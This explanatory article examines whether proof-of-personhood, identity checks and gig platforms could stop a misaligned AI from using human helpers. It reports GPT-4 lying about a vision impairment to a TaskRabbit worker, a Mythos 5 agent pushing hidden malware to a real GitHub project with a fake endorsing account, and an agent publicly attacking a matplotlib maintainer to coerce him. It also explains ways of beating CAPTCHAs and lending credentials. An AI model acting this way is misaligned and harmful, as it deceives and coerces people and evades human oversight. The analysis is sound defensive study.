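# Proof of personhood and identity checks against a misaligned AI that acquires human helpers

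## Why a misaligned AI would need people, and which checks stand in the way

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real and unique human, without necessarily showing which one. Banks, exchanges and platforms go further with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish a customer's legal identity and risk. Companies adopted both against spammers, fraudsters and money launderers, but the checks also interest people who worry about advanced AI. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept, would have to use the same accounts, shops and banks as everyone else for much of what it did, so a check that only a human can pass looks like an obstacle.

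A misaligned AI could have a human helper take a proof-of-personhood check for it. The AI could pay, deceive or persuade someone to help, and a real person passes any test of being human. A human helper is anyone whose action, identity or account serves an AI's plan. To borrow terms from fraud investigators, a helper who acts in a transaction while someone else stays hidden is a proxy, and whoever the proxy acts for is the principal.

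### What a helper supplies

A language model with an internet connection can write letters and software, trade, and rent a server, but it cannot be physically present anywhere. It needs a person to open the door of the server room, meet the landlord, or sit in front of the camera for a liveness check (a test that a live person is there, and not a photo, recording or generated video). It also needs someone with an address to collect parcels, and someone with a licence to buy controlled chemicals. Software can click "I agree", but courts look for a person or company that made the agreement. An AI also has no passport, so it cannot open a bank account or direct a company in its own name.

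An AI has no body with which to appear in person or collect items, though robots may narrow this gap. It also can't sign as a legal person or hold a legal identity, however capable it becomes, until legislators change the law. An AI could forge or steal an identity, as human criminals do, but someone who willingly lends theirs has a face that matches the passport. A helper may fill only one of these gaps and know about nothing else.

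### Karnofsky's argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains why an AI would seek human helpers. He considers only whether an AI could defeat humanity, not why it would try. His argument does not require superintelligence, only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. On his assumptions, training the AI takes about 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. Training therefore uses as much computation as running one copy for 10^16 seconds, or some 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

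Humans can turn off the servers this AI workforce runs on, so the AIs need servers that nobody will turn off. Karnofsky thinks they could get them through human allies, recruited through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The AIs could give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would have a hard time noticing, because on paper it would all be human property. He also considers a world that keeps AI scarce, where a single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself a few times and recruit a handful of people. From outside, this might look like a small firm renting computers for quantitative finance.

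Karnofsky rightly calls all this speculative. He says least about recruitment, the step that matters most for identity checks. He doesn't estimate how many people an AI would have to approach for each one who agrees, or how many of the others would report it. If recruits are easy to find and refusals go unreported, the AI could gain the handful of allies he describes with little effort or risk. If one approach in five ends with a call to the police, the plan looks much worse for the AI, particularly in the scenario where AI is scarce and it has the fewest copies to lose.

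### Four kinds of helper

Helpers differ in what they know and in what they hand over.

The **knowing hire** works for pay and knows that an AI is giving the instructions, but may not know what the job is for. Marketplaces where AI agents post jobs for people already exist. The **deceived hire** does a job, for pay or as part of their normal work, believing that the request comes from an ordinary person or firm. The **sympathiser** helps out of conviction or attachment and needs no pay. The persuasive power of AI systems, which researchers have begun to measure, matters mainly for this group. The **identity lender** lets the AI use their name, documents, face or accounts, and may do nothing else.

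Karnofsky's list includes people who act under threat. They most resemble knowing hires, but they act out of fear rather than for pay and have a much stronger reason to go to the police.

### Three questions a check can settle

An institution that runs a check wants an answer to at least one of three questions.

Bot detection and proof of personhood check whether a user is a person. Personhood credentials would do the same. These are digital credentials, limited to one per person per issuer, that prove the holder is a real person and reveal nothing else.

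*Which person?* This is the business of KYC checks, and of the payment controls that rest on them.

In end-use screening, suppliers of dangerous goods ask who the goods are for, what they will be used for and where they will end up. A delegation credential, a signed record that an AI agent acts for a particular person or organisation within stated limits, would provide part of this information. Investigators seek similar information when they look for one organiser behind many accounts, but they don't rely on anyone's answers.

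| Helper | Is this a person? | Which person? | For whom, and for what purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing hire | Passes | Passes, and leaves a true name on file | Has to lie, or keep quiet |
| Deceived hire | Passes | Passes, and leaves a true name on file | Answers honestly and wrongly |
| Sympathiser | Passes | Passes, and leaves a true name on file | Has to lie, and may be glad to |
| Identity lender | Passes at sign-up; the AI may run the account afterwards | Passes, but the name on file is not the one acting | The AI can answer in the lender's name |

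Every human helper can pass a personhood check, and can pass an identity check nearly as easily. The checks are still of some use. A true name on file gives the police somewhere to start, and a deceived hire has little reason to protect the client once the police arrive. Personhood checks also make it harder to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many by controlling many accounts. If each account needs its own human, an AI that wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand people.

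### A worker on TaskRabbit, 2023

The best-known case of an AI using a human helper comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the testing organisation METR, examine whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. During the test, the model encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for the solution. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

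The researchers gave GPT-4 substantial help. It could not browse the web, so a person carried out its steps there. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out, after reading ARC's fuller account, that the researchers had also suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 produced the lie itself, but ARC found it ineffective at the larger task of replicating itself.

A single case can't show how often such a lie would succeed, but it is a clear example of a hired worker being deceived. The worker asked the right question but had no way to check the answer. CAPTCHAs have since become a much weaker obstacle. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got past four CAPTCHA challenges in July 2026 while registering accounts with six network service providers.

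### The maintainer who refused, 2026

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

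In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the exercise and proposed a code change with malicious software hidden inside. On GitHub, where programmers share and review code, a project's maintainer must accept such a change before it becomes part of the code, so the agent needed a person's approval. It researched the maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. Most relevant here, it also opened a second account, which posed as another human user and endorsed the change, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog (Willison, 2026).

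An outsider spotted the malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Both accounts argued with him in public. Demir told Reuters that he had not realised they were AI agents, and that he began to doubt his conclusion because two of them disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with help from Anthropic's assistant Claude, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change.

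GitHub's sign-up process checked, at most, whether a person was there, and the agent got through without anyone checking which person it was. Demir and the maintainer judged purpose by looking at the code. Under a rule of one account per verified human, the agent would have needed two people to lend it their identities before the conversation could start. The rule would not have stopped a paid human reviewer with a genuine account.

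The Record notes that the agent's main strategy was social, whereas the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks relied on technical flaws. The earlier deceptions by AI systems that METR documented targeted automated graders.

The caveats are substantial. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The agent was trying to finish an assigned task, not to escape human control, and AISI could not establish whether or when it understood that its targets were real. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets.

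*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up at AISI that replayed the incident with simulated tools. Its results make it harder to attribute everything to the set-up. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Yet after about four insertions, the model more often than not answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to screen for purpose by questioning an AI agent, because the model's correct answers did not predict its conduct. In a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began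 the attack in 83% of runs, against 0 to 13% for three other models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. Part of that spread may not reflect real differences in behavior, because the later Anthropic models, which behaved best, also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, and GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tools were returning fabricated results. The scenarios all concerned hacking exercises, so the percentages do not carry over to an AI doing other work, such as running a business.

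When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical difficulty. In one example, it had failed to get an email account and had run into a CAPTCHA at GitHub. This suggests that practical barriers deterred this model more than moral concerns did. However, another AI model was simulating the internet and deciding what the tools returned, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong real sign-up checks are.

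Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside any test in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. Here too, the agent needed approval that only a particular, trusted person could give.

### Defensive technology and the people who run it

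Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is the best-known advocate of the view that better defences can make an AI takeover hard. His strategy, which he calls d/acc (defensive accelerationism), is to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power. He introduced it in "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) and developed it in "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025). His examples include air filtering, early detection of epidemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what they read. Proof of personhood also fits this strategy, and Buterin has written about it at length.

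In July 2025 Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the darker of its two endings, a misaligned AI kills most of humanity with engineered pathogens in 2030. Buterin accepted the scenario's speed for the sake of argument, but objected that only one side seemed to benefit from it. He argued that if AI can transform industry by 2030, other people's AI can also put filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps into buildings by then. Defenders can search their own software for holes with the same tools attackers use. To counter a superhumanly persuasive AI, he proposed that people run their own AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation.

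People run the defences, so a sufficiently capable AI would recruit somebody who already has trusted access rather than attack the filter or the firewall. That person could be the engineer who can switch the system off, the official who signs the exemption, or the maintainer whose approval sends code to every user. Karnofsky makes a similar point when he suggests that AIs might use threats to win the cooperation of political leaders, or of the chief executives of companies that run large numbers of AIs. He also argues that AIs would not keep one another in check if they shared goals that differ from ours and were willing to coordinate, because the defenders' own AIs would then be working against them.

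The force of this reply depends on the defence. Air filters in a million buildings have a million owners, and corrupting a few of them achieves little, which is one reason Buterin insists on spreading power out. The reply is strongest against a software project with a single maintainer, where one person's approval lets a change reach everyone who installs the software. The Mythos 5 agent targeted such a project. It failed, partly because the maintainer, Demir, could consult an AI when two strangers were telling him he was wrong, which is the kind of defence Buterin had in mind. That AI, Claude, came from the same developer as the agent, but it only had code to evaluate and no occasion to collude. The agent had nothing to offer Demir beyond a plausible bug fix and a false colleague. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance.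 Neither Buterin nor Karnofsky has evidence on what happens when an AI offers money or makes a threat, giving the person a reason to say yes.

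## What bot detection and proof of personhood prove

In the GitHub case, one AI agent ran two accounts and used the second to back up the first. A website can try to prevent this by watching for signs that a program is operating an account. It can also ask each new user for proof that a separate person enrolled. A human helper can defeat either method, but the burden on the AI differs.

### Puzzles and mouse movements

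CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Computer scientists developed it in the early 2000s. Early versions asked users to read distorted letters, which the software of the day did badly. Once software could read them, designers instead asked users to pick out photographs, slide a puzzle piece into place or click icons in order.

CAPTCHAs can be useful without stopping every bot. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that many sites only want to make mass abuse too expensive. Even before AI could solve the puzzles, a script could send each one to a paid human solver for a fraction of a cent, so the puzzles for a thousand accounts cost less than ten dollars.

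AI models have since become much better at solving CAPTCHAs themselves. In May 2025 the best agents still trailed people by 53 percentage points on *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark with 20 types of puzzle. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made new puzzles of the same types and gave 4,000 of them to people and models through the same interface. Two human annotators solved 94.1%. The commercial models GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model with nine billion parameters solved 11.4% before training and 71.7% afterwards. The untrained model failed mostly because it rarely got as far as pressing the submit button, which 16 of the 20 types required. The small model's result matters most here because anyone can run an open model and no developer can switch it off.

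Sites can make the test harder by checking how the user reached the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models in *HLL*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on clean web pages, 79% on cluttered pages, and 62% on harder versions of some puzzles. The researchers then accepted a right answer only if the clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight puzzle types where they could apply this rule, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%. If each attempt is independent, a program that succeeds 23.8% of the time needs about four tries on average, so the site also has to limit retries. The benchmark used its own rules, which do not reproduce a commercial detector. The newest GPT model in either 2026 benchmark is GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that got past four CAPTCHA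 challenges in July.

Many sites, with or without a puzzle, also study mouse movements, typing rhythm and the browser's "fingerprint", the combination of settings and technical details that distinguishes it from others. *FP-Agent* (2026) applies such signals to AI agents that browse the web. When *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested that detector, it flagged every agent with default input as automated, but often classed an agent as human once its input imitated a person's. Adler and colleagues expected this problem in 2024. As programs behave more like people, a site has to turn away more real people to keep catching them.

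According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), commercial bot detectors assume that traffic is either human or bot. A person who types what an AI tells them to type is human traffic, so a perfect detector would let them through.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Besides limiting each person to one credential per issuer, they require that nobody can link a holder's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. They describe several ways to build such a system. A simple version works as follows.

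To enrol, the applicant gives the issuer evidence with an offline component. They might appear in person, have their iris scanned, or present a passport that somebody once had to obtain in person. The issuer checks that this person has not enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can record that a passport number has been used without recording which credential it led to. The applicant's device creates a private key *k* and a matching public key *K*. The issuer adds *K* to its list of valid keys, *L*, and never sees *k*.

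**Proof.** Suppose the holder wants to join a forum. If they showed *K* to every service they used, the services could link their accounts. The device instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I know a private key that matches some public key on *L*." The forum learns that it is dealing with one of the issuer's credential holders, but not which one.

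**Pseudonym.** The forum also needs to know whether this holder has signed up before. The device therefore combines the private key with the name of the service:

*n* = H(*k*, *service*)

H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The holder's pseudonyms at a forum and a shop are then

*n*₁ = H(*k*, "forum")
*n*₂ = H(*k*, "shop")

The holder gets *n*₁ every time they visit the forum, so the forum can immediately detect a second sign-up, and if it bans *n*₁, the holder cannot return under a new name. Nobody who sees *n*₁ and *n*₂ can tell that they belong to the same person or recover *k*. Cryptographers call such a value a nullifier. Early electronic cash used similar values to stop people from spending the same digital coin twice. The zero-knowledge proof has to cover *n* as well as *k*, or the holder could make up a new pseudonym for each visit.

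**Expiry.** The issuer sets an end date, or checks from time to time that the original holder still has the credential.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers to coexist, so that nobody depends on a single one. This loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a service accepts credentials from *J* issuers and allows *m* accounts per credential, then *N* people can open at most *N* × *J* × *m* accounts. An AI would therefore need at least 334 people to open a thousand accounts on a service that accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential.

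The limit also applies to each service separately. One helper with one credential can open an account at every service that accepts it, and the cryptography prevents those services from linking the accounts. If one service bans the helper's account, the others learn nothing. Unlike an identity check, the credential leaves no name on file.

### Four ways of counting people

The cryptography protects only what the issuer established at enrolment, so proof of personhood depends heavily on the "root of trust", the evidence that an applicant is a new person.

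| Root of trust | How the issuer counts people | How one person might count twice | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | One credential per passport or tax number | By holding documents from two states | People without documents |
| Iris scan | Compares each new scan with earlier ones | By fooling or tampering with the scanner | People far from a scanner, or who refuse it |
| Social graph | Existing members vouch for new ones | By joining two circles that don't know each other | People with few connections |
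| Simultaneous gatherings | Everyone meets at the same hour, and each person present gets one token | By being in two places at once | People who can't attend that day |

Government ID is the easiest basis for a personhood credential, since states already check people's identities. A modern passport has a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a card. Adler and colleagues add that a credential can only be as reliable as the document behind it, and library cards are easier to collect in bulk than passports. Iris scans work for almost everyone, but the public has to trust the scanner. Even if a manufacturer publishes its designs, as World did, outsiders can't be sure that a particular machine follows them. Social graphs are good evidence that somebody exists but poor evidence that they have enrolled only once, so issuers can add a second method, such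 as biometrics, to catch duplicates.

The gatherings, which researchers call pseudonym parties, need no document and no record of anyone's body. Adler and colleagues mention them only as a way to choose the first trusted members of a social graph. They are inconvenient to attend, and the organisers have to repeat them to keep the tokens current. This makes them harder for an AI with human helpers to get around, because every helper has to attend every gathering in person, whereas a helper with a passport might need only a few minutes, once.

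### World ID

The best-known working system is World ID. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Alex Blania and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, launched it in 2023 as part of the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin and offered tokens for enrolling. Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA* describes the procedure. The applicant stands in front of the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs their eyes. Software converts the iris pattern into an anonymous code, which becomes a verified World ID. A service that asks for proof receives confirmation that a unique person is there, but no name, address or face.

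World also offers two weaker checks, in which the user either scans the chip in an official identity document or takes a selfie. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can fake a selfie of a person holding their supposed driving licence. A service that accepts "World ID" without specifying the level may therefore be accepting much weaker proof than an iris scan.

World's figures are easy to misread. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* gives 450 million sign-ups, or about one person in eighteen worldwide. In July 2026, however, World claimed 39 million users and just over 18 million people verified by an Orb, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*. The same announcement mentions more than 475 million proofs issued, so Biometric Update probably mistook proofs for people. The 18 million figure is World's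 count of distinct humans.

The share of users with an Orb scan has hardly changed. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* found 26.1 million IDs and 12.35 million verified people in April 2025, or 47%, and the July 2026 figures give about 46%. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that only about 1.1 million users were in North America. An American service that required an Orb scan would shut out nearly all its customers.

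In June 2026, after laying off staff, Tools for Humanity said it would charge the applications that use World ID to verify people, keep it free for the people themselves, and shrink World's presence in most countries. It would concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Biometric Update names Zoom, Okta and DocuSign as partners and says the company also wants financial institutions as customers. Tinder uses World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile, and a concert tool reserves tickets for verified humans. World also markets World ID to developers of AI agents, which can carry proof that a verified person is behind them.

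World ID suits the problems that most of these customers have. A ticket seller wants to stop one buyer from posing as five hundred, and a video-call service wants to know that the face on the screen is not a deepfake. A bank also has to know who the customer is and where the money comes from, which a proof of uniqueness does not establish.

Under the new plan the company also wants people to use Orbs without staff present. It had already told Fortune (2025) that shoppers would one day use them like cash machines. This should make enrolment cheaper and easier, but it also removes an attendant who might notice, say, that the same man keeps bringing in strangers and telling them what to do.

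Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have challenged the project, although some governments later lifted their restrictions. Payment was a central issue in several disputes. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company from paying people for scans, because the money could distort their consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there, and objected to its use of inducements to obtain consent.

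Payment also affects security because it attracts people who want the tokens and have no use for the credential, and they lose least by giving it to somebody else. If more banks, employers and dating sites ask for World ID, holders will have more reason to keep it. But an AI that borrows the credential could then use it in more places, so it should be willing to pay more. World's user numbers don't show which effect is stronger.

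### Lending and theft

In the notation above, a service that accepts a proof has established that somebody knows a *k* whose public key is on *L*, and that this *k* has not been used to sign up before. If the issuer did its job, one person enrolled once. The proof contains no information about who holds the device today or who chose the words the account is about to post.

Adler and colleagues claim that AI systems cannot forge personhood credentials and that malicious actors will struggle to obtain many of them. Both claims are plausible for a well-run issuer, and they are enough to address the paper's main concerns, such as fake crowds and banned users who return under new names. The paper also describes, as speculation, AI agents that create false personas to get into open-source software projects, which the Mythos 5 agent did two years later.

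The paper says that transfer is difficult to prevent, although some cryptographic methods make it harder. Many of its concessions about transfer are in footnotes. If a service sets no limit on accounts per credential, the paper predicts "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and then hand their accounts to an AI. Even with a limit, somebody could give their one verified dating profile to an AI and tell it to run a scam, but the paper argues that a fraudster with one profile will do less damage than a fraudster with hundreds.

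This reply is effective against anyone who needs many people, but much weaker against an AI that needs only a handful of allies, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Five willing holders give the AI five genuine credentials without exceeding any per-person limit.

The remedies also work better against theft than against lending. The owner of a stolen credential will report the loss, and an early expiry date limits the damage even if they don't. A lender won't report anything, and will come back if the issuer asks the original holder to prove themselves again. Renewal still has some value, because monthly renewal gives each helper twelve chances a year to lose interest, ask for more money or tell someone, but the issuer can't tell a faithful helper from an ordinary user.

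An issuer that readily replaces lost credentials makes theft less rewarding, because the thief's copy soon stops working. But unless the issuer can cancel the old credential, it risks giving a second one to someone who still has the first. To cancel it, the issuer has to know which credential belonged to whom, and the privacy rules discourage keeping that record.

After sign-up, a service can look for signs that an AI has taken over an account, such as activity at all hours. Adler and colleagues suggest this, which means the service again relies on behavioural detection.

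### Privacy and exclusion

The simplest objection to personhood credentials is that some people won't be able to get them. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often struggle to keep theirs. Older people may find the technology hard to use. Adler and colleagues answer that services should accept several kinds of credential and make them optional for basic access. They also argue, fairly, that doing nothing excludes people too, because sites that can no longer tell humans from machines will start to treat every stranger as suspect. But if credentials are optional for basic access, an AI can use the parts of the service that don't require one, so the check protects only what the service reserves for verified users.

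Civil liberties groups worry more about surveillance, particularly where biometrics are involved. The cryptography protects well against this, since neither the issuer nor the services can trace a holder through the credential. But sites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site could ask users to upload a passport photo on the pretext of renewing their credential. People who don't trust the mathematics may also speak less freely, whether or not it is sound. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and readers might then dismiss their writing as the work of bots.

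Having many issuers would prevent any single one from silencing anybody, as Adler and colleagues propose. But more issuers also mean more credentials per person, and a service that wants a strict limit will be tempted to accept only one or two issuers. Adler and colleagues recommend letting each person hold a few credentials but not many, and they admit that this leaves services with awkward choices about whom to trust.

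Issuers could also create credentials for people who do not exist. For a misaligned AI, an employee who could add keys to the list would be more useful than hundreds of people who lend it their credentials, and the privacy protections would make the false credentials hard to distinguish from real ones in use. The proposed safeguards are outside audits and open-source software. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of recorded enrolments, but this works only if someone other than that employee keeps the enrolment records.

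## Hiring people through gig platforms

An AI that needs a person for an errand or a signature can hire one on a gig platform without having to persuade them to support it. On these websites, people do short jobs for pay, and the operator handles the bookings and payments. GPT-4's helper in 2023 came from one such platform, TaskRabbit. RentAHuman, a marketplace for AI agents to hire people, has operated since February 2026. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo runs it with his co-founder, Patricia Tani.

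### From posting to payment

Around the start of October 2026, a worker hired through RentAHuman earned $70 for standing for two hours in a square in central Budapest with a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job". An AI agent could have posted the job, but the client was actually Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist and doctoral student who posted it as a piece of art, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026).

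An agent's owner first connects the agent to the site through an API (an interface for requests from other programs) or MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use outside services). The agent can then search the profiles by place, skill and hourly rate and write to one worker directly. If nobody stands out, it publishes a job, which the site calls a bounty, and picks from the applicants, as Becher (2026) explains in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. The client's money stays in escrow until the client approves the work. The worker sends proof, such as a photo with the time and place attached, and the agent checks it and releases the payment. The site adds an 18% fee to the price, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, so a $70 job paid this way costs the client $82.60.

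The worker goes through several checks to earn the $70. RentAHuman tells clients to look at a worker's "profile verification" before choosing. A verified account costs $9.99 a month, so some genuine workers will go without one. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) is a lawyer's account of signing up from Iran and learning during registration that bounties were not available there. Workers who want ordinary money withdraw it through the payment company Stripe, which has to know whom it is paying. Workers also have to prove they did the job.

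The client needs a way to pay and must accept the site's terms, which make clients responsible for what their agents do. A card payment records a name, though a cryptocurrency payment may not. The client states the task, the place and the proof required, but need not explain the purpose. In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, and the posting gave no reason.

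Older platforms also check workers more closely than clients. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, where businesses paid people small sums for online tasks, on 30 September 2026, according to the site's *FAQs*. In July its help page still had separate headings on identity verification for American and foreign workers. The *Participation Agreement* required clients, called requesters, to declare that they were adults with authority to bind themselves or their company. The *Acceptable Use Policy* allowed Amazon to suspend an account after misuse.

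TaskRabbit checks workers' identities and criminal records, while clients need little more than contact details and a payment card. Fiverr can ask sellers for an identity document. Upwork checks clients a little more and shows freelancers whether it has verified a client's payment method. A working card is good evidence that somebody will pay, but it doesn't establish who wrote the job post.

Platforms have ordinary reasons to check workers more closely than clients. A TaskRabbit worker may enter the client's home, and a platform that pays workers must follow tax and anti-money-laundering rules. Clients are also usually scarcer than workers, so a platform has more to lose by deterring them.

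### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) made the first measurement of a marketplace where AI agents hire people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, they downloaded every posting visible through RentAHuman's public interface on 20 February 2026, which gave them 303 postings from the previous two weeks. They note that Fiverr and Upwork, like RentAHuman, hold money in escrow and take almost any kind of task, but that RentAHuman gives programs fuller access and reaches further into the physical world.

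The server gave each posting an identifier based on how the client had logged in. People or programs using the ordinary website posted 204 jobs. Another 52 came through the API, from 18 keys, and 47 came through MCP, from ten accounts. Mehta and Deshkumar call these last two channels programmatic, and together they account for 99 postings, or 32.7%. The site also had a field for the type of client, but it was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, so workers could not use it to tell a person from a program.

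The 99 programmatic postings show clear signs of automation. About 42% of them came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of those made on the website. One MCP account posted 20 jobs under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Several accounts reused templates. One system's posting gave workers an address for their results that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake a person writing for other people would be unlikely to make.

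But these signs point to software, which need not be an autonomous AI. A person could have produced all of them with a short script or by telling a chatbot to post twenty jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this, listing a misaligned agent among their possible attackers but calling it only "partially observed". Their evidence is an account named "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and an agent named "Clawdia", which asked for a cold drink to be brought to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Neither case shows that the agent's user was unaware of the job.

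They describe 32.7% as a lower bound because a program can also use the website through a browser. This is reasonable for automated postings, but the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on postings by autonomous AI, since a person may have been behind any number of the 99.

Reporters who tried to work for an AI found few real AI employers. Reece Rogers of Wired offered his time at $20 an hour and then at $5, and no agent contacted him, according to Futurism. A client accepted him for one job, delivering flowers to Anthropic for $110, which proved to be publicity for an AI start-up. When he didn't deliver them, the agent sent him ten messages by the next day and then wrote to his work email. He earned nothing, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). In TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA*, a second reporter found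 that people had posted most of the jobs, and that some of those posted by AI were tests that told workers not to apply. This account seems to be a translated reprint, so it deserves less weight, but Liteplo also told iProfesional that the people who run or use AI agents usually post the jobs.

In the most recent count, which iProfesional reported in October 2026, clients had labelled 676 of 779 postings as human, 72 (9%) as an AI agent or bot, and 31 as something else. Nobody can check these labels. None of the four workers in the report had ever had a job from an AI.

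RentAHuman's headline numbers are much larger. In its first days the site listed more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 AI agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express. Becher reports that by March it had about 590,000 workers and, by Tani's count, some 5,500 completed jobs. Clubic found more than 800,000 profiles in September, and the site's home page later gave 787,000. Profiles are free to create. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report from the first weeks that only a fraction of users had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they then needed to be paid. Gizmodo also reported that a business client the founder had mentioned was his own employer. Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) calls the site's success "symbolic for now".

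This is weak evidence that AI agents are hiring many people, but better evidence that an AI with money would find applicants, because many people have signed up and few jobs are available.

### What the postings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 postings and marked them as relevant to security or not, without seeing the other's labels. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on and sorted the relevant postings into six classes of abuse.

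| Class of abuse | Postings | Median pay per worker | Most workers sought in one posting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 | 100 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 | Sitting job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | 10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
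| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 | Following an account |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

They report strong agreement between the two coders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

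Here *p*ₒ is the share of postings on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. They disagreed on 24 of the 303, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. If each coder marked about a sixth of the postings as relevant, which is close to the final share, *p*ₑ is 0.72 and κ is about 0.72. With 24 disagreements, κ could not have reached 0.86 whatever share they marked as relevant. A κ of 0.72 is still respectable, but the labels are less reliable than the paper suggests.

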